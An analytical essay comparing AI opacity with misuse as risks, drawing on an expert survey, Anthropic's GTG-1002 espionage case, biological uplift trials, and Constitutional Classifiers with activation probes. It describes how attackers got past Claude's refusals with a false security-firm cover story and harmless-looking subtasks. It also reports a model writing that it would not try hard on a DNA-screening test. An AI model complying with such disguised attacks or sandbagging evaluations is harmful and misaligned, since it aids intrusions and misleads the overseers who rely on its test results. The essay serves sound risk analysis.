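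The panel still gave opacity, like every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and opacity was not one of them, so its score was between 5% and 10%. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 12%, so the panel thought they were between 1.2 and 2.4 times as likely as opacity to cause a catastrophe.

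I would not lean heavily on the 5%.

People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in each out of caution. Even the welfare of AI systems, which the severity scale did not properly fit, reached 5%.

The category is also broader than opacity. Its definition covers difficulty in understanding or explaining an AI system's decisions, which can lead to mistrust, trouble holding anyone accountable, and errors that nobody finds or corrects. "Transparency" can also cover corporate secrecy. One panellist wrote that black boxes had already caused deaths, citing the Boeing crashes. But the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 Max was conventional code, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Interpretability research would not have helped the pilots, though a manual that described the software might have.

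### A risk "in itself"?

One panellist did not believe that a lack of transparency had meaningful implications for society "in itself". They argued that it was better to count any harm it did under the risks that followed from it. They still gave it a low but nonzero chance of causing harm, because it might contribute to those risks.

Another panellist named opacity, misalignment and disinformation as top concerns. They thought opacity and misalignment were closely connected, because without interpretability people cannot know "whether an AI model is lying to us". They added that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons and then fail unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation.

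The two panellists may disagree less than they seem to. Both think opacity does its damage indirectly. If a model lies to its users, that is misalignment whether or not anyone can detect the lie, but an undetectable lie will probably do more damage. The sceptical panellist would count all of that damage under misalignment, while the worried one would also blame opacity for some of it.

### The counting problem

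If a survey lists a cause beside its effects, the cause will score low when people count the harm only under the effects. Suppose doctors had to rate lung cancer, heart disease and smoking as three separate threats to life. A doctor who had already counted the deaths from lung cancer and heart disease might count little under smoking except deaths from house fires started by cigarettes, which would make smoking look like a minor problem.

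Some of the panel's comments suggest that this happened to opacity, because they discuss consequences of not understanding the model under other headings. One panellist, writing about dangerous capabilities, said they emerge as developers make systems larger and are therefore hard to predict and control. Another, writing about misalignment, said there was no unified theory of how a model comes to have goals. A third, writing about discrimination, said nobody could trace a biased output to a particular choice in training.

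A cause can still score high, however. Competitive dynamics tied for first place, although a race between companies does harm mostly by making other things go wrong. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, describing competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panellist revised their scores after deciding that quite severe harms could be traced back to racing. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly caused other harms.

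So at least some panellists counted the later effects of a cause. They may have done this more readily for racing than for opacity, perhaps because the definition of racing mentions the release of unsafe systems, while that of opacity mentions mistrust and compliance. The rankings would also fit if they counted the effects of both and thought those of opacity were smaller.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose misuse causes 20 points of expected harm, misalignment causes 10, and opacity causes 1 point of its own, such as through disputes over decisions that nobody can explain. For simplicity, the example treats these as separate amounts that add up to 31 points. On a list like the panel's, opacity ranks last by a wide margin.

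The table shows two possibilities for how much of this harm would disappear if developers understood their models. They differ only in how much misuse depends on opacity.

| | Expected harm | Due to opacity, if it accounts for 30% of misuse | Due to opacity, if it accounts for 5% of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Misalignment (60% due to opacity) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Opacity's own harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
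| Total | 31 | 13 | 8 |

With the 30% share, opacity is responsible for 13 points, more than misalignment. With the 5% share, it is responsible for 8 and falls behind misalignment again. Both totals are far above opacity's 1 point on the original list. But the overall harm is still 31 points, because most of opacity's total also counts as misuse or misalignment.

If opacity accounted for 60% of misalignment in this example, it would also have to account for 65% of misuse to match misuse. If it accounted for all misalignment, it would still have to account for 45% of misuse. Those shares of misuse are hard to believe, because so much misuse involves ordinary-looking requests or models that anyone can download and modify.

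The result depends just as much on the size of the misalignment risk. If misalignment accounted for 30 points and misuse for 10, opacity would account for 19.5 points even with the 5% share, nearly twice as much as misuse. So two people could agree about what interpretability can do and still disagree about whether opacity matters more than misuse. The panel's figures imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe from misalignment if nobody makes extra efforts, close to the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

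Those percentages cannot simply replace the invented points, because the real risks overlap and one disaster can set off another. Without extra efforts, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six had at least 5%. These add up to at least 210%, which cannot be the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen.

A total of 13 points also wouldn't mean that a government should spend 13 parts of its budget on interpretability. The total describes only opacity's causal role, one of the four things people may mean when they say opacity matters as much as misuse. A filter might prevent the same 6 points of misuse sooner and more cheaply than interpretability would. Saeri and colleagues make the related point that a measure applied to a model, such as an alignment technique, protection of the model's parameters, or a filter on its inputs and outputs, can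 reduce several risks at once.

The researchers asked how much of each harm would remain after unspecified pragmatic efforts to reduce it. A survey could get closer to the answer by asking how much would remain if developers understood their models well. With the pragmatic efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, but this does not show misuse is especially easy to reduce because, as the researchers point out, a risk that starts higher has further to fall.

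### Guesses by volunteers

All these figures are subjective, and the panel had more past cases to draw on for cybercrime than for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are. They also warn that specialists tend to rate extreme events as more likely than forecasters with good track records do.

The panel consisted of volunteers. The team could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers, and they may be especially worried about their own field. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

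These biases probably raised all the scores, but it is less clear that they favoured misuse over opacity, since specialists in each were rating their own subject. The date of the survey may matter more for that comparison, because the panel gave its last answers in November 2025, before companies disclosed the break-ins by research models that Holz described. Knowing about those cases might have led some panellists to rate misalignment higher.

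## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

In November 2025, the month the survey panel finished its ratings, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) details the campaign and labels the group GTG-1002. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking.

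The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and work through long tasks on its own.

Human operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work on its own. To get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences.

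Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure that presumably leaves out the effort of building the software. Anthropic also estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

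Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check everything because they, like Anthropic, could not tell when the model was wrong by looking inside it. In that respect, research that made Claude more reliable would have helped the spies.

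Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity set off its detection systems. At the campaign's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Over the following ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. But banning accounts could not by itself remove intruders from victims' networks. The group had already taken data from some victims, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

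### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers criticized Anthropic's report. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, an article on the German technology news site heise, quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that defenders could look for in their own systems.

Beaumont's complaint is more serious, because it means outsiders have had to take most of the story on trust. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since the same report recommends Claude for defending against attacks, but the company was also admitting that spies had used prompts to get past Claude's safeguards.

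In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things nobody else can. He asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. This seems to misread the figure, which is the model's share of the work, not the share of requests it granted. The false cover story and the division of the work into harmless-looking jobs partly explain why the model complied. Since then, several developers have disclosed intrusions by agents that no user had directed to attack. These involved later models, but they make the reported degree of autonomy easier to believe.

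Anthropic has revisited the case in some detail once, in Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, and gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on a new risk scale. The group's list of 30 techniques was ordinary. The median was 16, but several low-risk users had more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because it had an AI agent link the techniques into a continuous operation. Their explanation is plausible, but they work for Anthropic and used its data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

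### The case for putting misuse first

People who would put misuse first can point out that it is already doing harm. Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described GTG-1002's methods in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

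Misuse also involves opponents who adapt, so defenders who wait a year will face attackers with another year of practice. In the 2026 report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

Many of the remedies don't depend on understanding the model. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts without anyone explaining how Claude carried out its tasks. Patching a software flaw protects a company whether a person or a model discovered the flaw. A government that wanted to reduce losses this year could pay for more monitoring and faster patching without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

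Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, made an early version of this argument. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he urged people to worry less exclusively about robots taking over and "think a lot more about what criminals, including terrorists, might do" with language models. Later that year, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he wrote that he was much more worried about bad actors misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over.

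But Marcus was ranking misuse above a machine takeover, not above opacity. In the second post, he also called our poor understanding of neural networks "a serious problem", because it makes them hard to debug and predict. In the first, he wrote that the choice between present and future risks was "not an either/or situation".

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, is another awkward person to cite in support of putting misuse first. He said in May 2023 that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things (Fortune, 2023). But in the interview that Marcus was annotating, he also warned that AI systems might take over from humanity.

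The weak point in the argument is that adaptive attackers will also adapt to bans and monitoring. During the ShinyHunters intrusions, attackers stole one victim's API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use an AI model, and ran further attacks with a stolen key for about three weeks. Banning the attackers' own accounts would not have stopped them, because they were using somebody else's. Anthropic can also describe only the operations it caught, so its reports are bound to make detection look more successful than it is. The case for spending on these measures now is still strong, but the spending will have to continue for as long as the attacks continue.

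### What incident databases leave out

Anthropic's cases are a selection of the most striking ones, so they don't show how common misuse is. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) classifies a broader sample of 869 incidents, recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the harms, and about two-thirds of that was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

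Rao and colleagues compared this with the risks that experts write about. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in a large collection drawn from research, and only 4% of those that developers mentioned in the documentation for their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They conclude that both groups have a blind spot. The 4% is poor evidence about companies such as Anthropic, though, because Hugging Face hosts the work of many individual developers and 96% of the risk sections on the site were exact duplicates.

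Discrimination and toxic content made up the largest category of harm, at 27%, and failures of safety or capability came to 24%. Misuse comes first only if one adds misinformation, at 13%, some of which is a model getting its facts wrong.

"Lack of transparency or interpretability" accounted for less than 1% of the harms, or about eight incidents at most. The percentages count incidents without regard to severity, so they don't show that misuse does more than twenty times as much damage as opacity. News reports are also a poor source of evidence about opacity, because journalists can identify a swindler and a victim but rarely ask whether a better understanding of the system would have prevented the harm.

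Rao and colleagues' example of a safety failure is an incident in the database in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Perhaps engineers with a better understanding of the robot would have foreseen the accident, or perhaps keeping the cans out of its way would have been enough. We can't tell which from a short news report, so the accident counts as a safety failure and none of it is attributed to opacity. Harms that develop slowly are even less likely to appear in the database because, as Rao and colleagues note, they are harder to trace and make the news less often.

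If AI incident records listed several contributing factors for each harm, as air accident reports usually do, opacity's share would rise, though nobody knows by how much.

The database must miss a lot of misuse too. Successful spying is rarely reported, and the public knows about GTG-1002 only because Anthropic decided to disclose it.

### How much AI adds to an attack

Criminals and spies broke into computers long before they had language models, so only part of the harm in these cases is due to AI. To judge that part, we need to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate uplift for nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the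 chance an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

Small improvements can raise the expected loss quickly in a model like this because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes $45 million.

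Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and they increased most for phishing by amateurs. The exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable institutions, the scenario closest to GTG-1002.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because a model can do 90% of the work in an operation that skilled spies could have carried out without it. The uplift is then mainly in speed and scale. The estimates also assumed that AI tools would sometimes mislead expert attackers, as Claude did when it invented passwords.

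The espionage result may also be an artefact of the method. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for most scenarios. In the two exceptions, these simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which was enough to lower the average. Nine human experts rated one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses, and expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

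The general finding that AI helps many attackers is easier to accept. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned users posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year ending March 2026 to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Neither piece of work includes an estimate for opacity, so neither can show whether opacity or misuse is the bigger problem.

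### Would interpretability have stopped the campaign sooner?

Examining Claude's internal workings during a single job would probably have revealed little, because the operators' software, which ran outside the model, combined the jobs into espionage. Knowing who the customer was would have been more useful. Anthropic now routes some requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through a programme for verified security professionals.

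Claude's later jobs included some that were much less innocent, such as sorting stolen data by its value to intelligence services, writing detailed records of the attack, and keeping track of the operation over several days. By then the text it was processing contained plenty of clues to the misuse. A monitor that read the model's activations might have detected the attack before the volume of requests made it noticeable. An ordinary filter that read the same text might have done so too, so interpretability deserves credit only for what the filter would have missed. DeepMind's disappointing attempt to detect harmful intent with sparse autoencoders is a reason not to assume that interpretability would have caught much more.

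Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and its "probes". They do not define "probes", but researchers normally use the word for small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect a topic or state. If Anthropic means the same thing, a modest product of interpretability research is already helping to catch attackers. This would support Amodei's claim that looking inside models can reduce misuse, but it would not show that anyone needs a full explanation of the model, since a probe can work without one.

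Anthropic has said when it noticed the campaign but not when the campaign began, so we cannot say how much time an earlier alarm would have saved. An alarm before the first successful break-in could have prevented most of the damage. Interpretability would have helped less during the ten days after detection, which Anthropic's investigators spent finding the group's other accounts and working out whom it had attacked.

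## Biological weapons: limiting misuse without knowing what a model can do

Anthropic found GTG-1002 by noticing unusual traffic after the attacks had begun. The first biological weapon made with a model's help could kill a very large number of people, so developers try to judge beforehand how much help a model could give. Opacity makes this harder, because nobody can look up what information about viruses a model contains. Even someone who cares only about misuse therefore has a reason to worry about opacity.

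### How developers test for biological uplift

The cheapest tests are exams. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) reports that on one set of virology questions that include images, human experts averaged 22% and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time, scored 56%. Developers also set longer tasks with many steps, and hire specialists to play the attacker and rate the help they get. Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help a real attacker. Some participants plan an attack on paper with the model's help while others have only the internet, and independent experts grade the plans. These trials tend to be small. In Anthropic's 2026 chemical trial, seven chemists had the model and three did not.

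A model that refuses dangerous questions would look safer in these tests than it is, so Anthropic runs many of them on a "helpful-only" version with the refusals removed. Even without refusals, a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Testers can't know when they have tried enough prompts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, estimates that people taking one of Anthropic's biological design tests had two to ten times the resources that the model had. Someone who later gives the same model more resources might get better results.

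Some evidence also suggests that models hold back on tests. Anthropic had another model grade test transcripts from the helpful-only Mythos 5 for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine random samples that scored above a cut-off. In six, Mythos 5 wrote about whether it should refuse a task and then made a proper attempt. In two others, on a test about getting past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order, it wrote that it did not intend to try very hard.

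Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have changed its conclusions much, partly because several of its most important tests involved harmless biology, where the model had no reason to underperform. That seems reasonable, but the check relied on what the model wrote, and Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes recognizes that it is being tested without writing that it does. A model could also underperform without writing that it is doing so. Interpretability could be valuable here because a model that lacks an ability and one that has it but isn't using it get the same low test score, while a tool that reads activations might distinguish them.

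High scores are also hard to interpret, because a plan that impresses a panel of experts can still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. In May 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters against misuse and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

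Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with these protections, although the company had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The company also wanted to practise using the protections before they became essential. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard.

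OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk. Fortune (2025) took the rating to mean that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The *ChatGPT agent system card* is more cautious and says OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card says the same about the reasoning version of OpenAI's next main model.

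ChatGPT Agent's High rating may have reflected a change in OpenAI's caution as much as in the technology. The ailabwatch blog post *ChatGPT Agent* found that the agent performed similarly to past models like o3, which had not been rated High.

A developer can partly get around its ignorance of a model when protection is cheap compared with the possible harm, because acting without proof then makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter costs $10 million a year and would prevent half of the disasters that a model might otherwise enable. If one disaster would cost $100 billion, the filter pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of a disaster without it is above 0.02%. A developer that thinks the chance is between 0.1% and 5% doesn't need a more precise estimate before switching on the filter.

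The drawback is that precautionary ratings are less informative. A government official who reads that a model is rated "High" cannot tell whether the developer found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out. The difference matters if the official has to decide how much to spend on vaccines or on screening DNA orders.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While the companies were making these decisions, researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were running the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to learn skills needed to make a virus from its genetic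 sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using language models, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what AI could contribute with those filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

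The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

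Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five of the trial's tasks, which also included basic measuring skills. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, AI probably helped a little, but it could have slightly lowered the chance of success, and it is unlikely to have multiplied that chance by more than about two and a half. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% without AI to roughly 9% with it.

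Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they typically did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, though nobody tested that.

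The models were worst on the DNA task, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. During the trial, the people with AI came to think it was less useful, while the people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

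Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how often beginners would succeed and how much AI would help them. Their mistake shows the risk of using a model's exam results to predict what a person could do with its help.

Even a complete understanding of the models would not have corrected that mistake. Researchers might have been able to predict that the models would get DNA sequences wrong, though an ordinary test could show that too. They still could not have predicted how well an undergraduate would follow written advice, or how much more the student would learn by watching a video. Some of the uncertainty about misuse is about people and laboratories, and interpretability research does not reduce it.

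The trial gives very little information about the models of 2026. GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, so most of the evidence comes from older systems. Newer models make fewer errors in some of the work where the trial's models failed, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial did not measure the most that AI can help a novice today, so an official would be wrong to quote 2.62 as that limit. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

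The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one project. AI might be either more or less helpful with those parts than it was with the laboratory tasks.

### One threshold assumed, another not crossed

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

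Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, but writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model has. It gave the same status to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and later to Claude Sonnet 5.5. These classifications are still precautions, although the evidence behind them is stronger than it was in 2025. The tests suggest that Mythos 5 could save even experts a lot of time. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a model can save an expert time without enabling a beginner to grow cells. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

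The decision about CB-2 was closer. The best evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, and two of the other three teams beat every specialist team. The judges estimated that without AI the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

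This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, at least on one task. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without AI.

However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new and tended to overcomplicate designs. It sometimes carried out plans even after pointing out flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought the model would probably speed up a well-funded expert team working on a new weapon and materially improve the team's chances.

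ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to Anthropic's documents, reports that an earlier version of the CB-2 threshold covered models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The current version covers models that can take a leading specialist's place. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that materially improves an expert team's chances looks closer to the old description than to the new one. In a case this close, the finding that Mythos 5 is below the threshold depends partly on how Anthropic chose to word it.

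Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised how it reaches them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the ASL-3 decision was correct but that the process behind it was "breaking down". The outside review of Mythos 5.1 also agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

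More experts and an independent check would make the judgment more trustworthy, but the model would remain just as opaque. Anthropic has begun to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift towards assessing overall risk and says that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests. If every new model passes a test, the developer can no longer use it to judge which of them is more dangerous.

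Anthropic again added protections without waiting for proof. It restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters. When someone using Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps asks about advanced biology, a filter can pass the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

These precautions are more of a burden than the earlier ones, because researchers lose some of the help they are paying for. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions set off the filters. Anthropic acknowledges that it put wide coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner, and it is setting up a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access. Better knowledge of the model's abilities would be more useful here than in 2025,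 since it could show which restrictions are unnecessary.

### Filters that read the conversation

Anthropic's main filters against biological misuse are called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. Another language model uses the list to produce many artificial conversations, some harmful and some innocent. Anthropic trains the filters to tell them apart and can retrain them when it revises the list.

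*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one filter for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. The second filter checked each reply as it was being written, so it could stop a harmful one partway through. Both filters were themselves language models and read only text. Nobody could explain in detail how they reached their decisions, or how the model they protected produced its answers. Anthropic judged the filters by testing how well they worked.

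The system worked fairly well, but it added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real requests. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests would block 3,800 of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, so 0.38% is not an error rate, but dangerous requests are rare enough that many of the blocked requests were probably harmless.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced these drawbacks. The researchers began with a filter that reads the question and answer together, because an answer that looks innocent by itself may look different beside the question that prompted it. This filter was more accurate but used about 50% more compute than their version of the older pair, so they added a smaller filter that checks everything first and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger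 one.

The earlier filters used only text. The next improvement used the activations of the model answering the question. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The formula is p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

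For example, if a model had just two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 1.5 and 0.5 with a constant of −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe would give about an 82% probability that the conversation is harmful. A real probe uses far more activations. During training, the researchers average its scores over a run of neighbouring words so that one odd word does not make a whole conversation look harmful.

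Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce its activations anyway to answer. In the final system, a probe checks all the traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a filter that reads the text.

Anthropic paid people to search each version for a jailbreak that worked on many forbidden questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

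| Version | What it reads | Computing cost (question-and-answer filter = 1) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | Text | about 0.67 | 18.7 |
| One filter for both together | Text | 1 | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | Text | about 0.19 | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then a probe and a text filter | Activations and text | less than 0.025 | Lowest of the four |

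When Anthropic ran the final version on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million instead of 3,800. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single jailbreak had gotten detailed answers to all eight questions.

These figures come from Anthropic's own staff and depend on small numbers. The 8.9 in the table, for instance, represents two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The attacks also don't rule out serious flaws in the final version. Attackers in the paid programme also failed to find a jailbreak of the previous version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found some after a lot of effort and with automated tools.

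### How much of this needed interpretability?

Most of the improvement in protection came before anyone used activations. A text-only filter that read the question and answer together roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. Text-only systems were also enough for Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in 2025.

Before adding probes, Cunningham and colleagues had already cut the cost of the question-and-answer filter by a factor of 5.4, by checking traffic in two stages and using newer, more efficient models. The system with probes cut the remaining cost by a factor of about eight, for a total reduction of more than 40 times. As a rough guide, if the old pair of filters added 23% to the cost of running a model, the original question-and-answer filter would add about 35%, and the system with probes less than 1%. The real figure will differ because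 the researchers tested the versions with different models.

Lowering the cost of a filter can improve safety, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep the filter on if it adds 1% to the bill than if it adds 23%. Smaller developers might be able to afford one too. A cheap filter also makes it less important to know exactly what a model can do, because a company can afford to use it on models whose danger is still uncertain.

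The probes also seem to add some accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text filter together did better than either alone, which suggests that each caught things the other missed. A larger text filter might have caught the same things using more compute, so this doesn't prove that the activations contained information missing from the text.

Google has also added probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Simple tools for reading activations have therefore moved from research into products, which is a success for the idea that developers should look inside their models.

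Probing is still a modest kind of interpretability, because a probe detects patterns of activity without explaining them. The filters' success supports using partial knowledge of a model's internals now, but it is only weak evidence that a fuller explanation would make it possible to block every jailbreak, as Amodei hopes.

These probes can detect that a conversation is about dangerous biology, but they cannot measure how much the answer would help the person who reads it, which is the uncertainty that made the filters necessary. To assess that, developers still rely on exams, expert panels and occasional laboratory trials.

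These filters work only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the model's parameters. Preventing such a theft depends on the security of Anthropic's computers.

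## Two experiments on hidden faults: emergent misalignment and a planted objective

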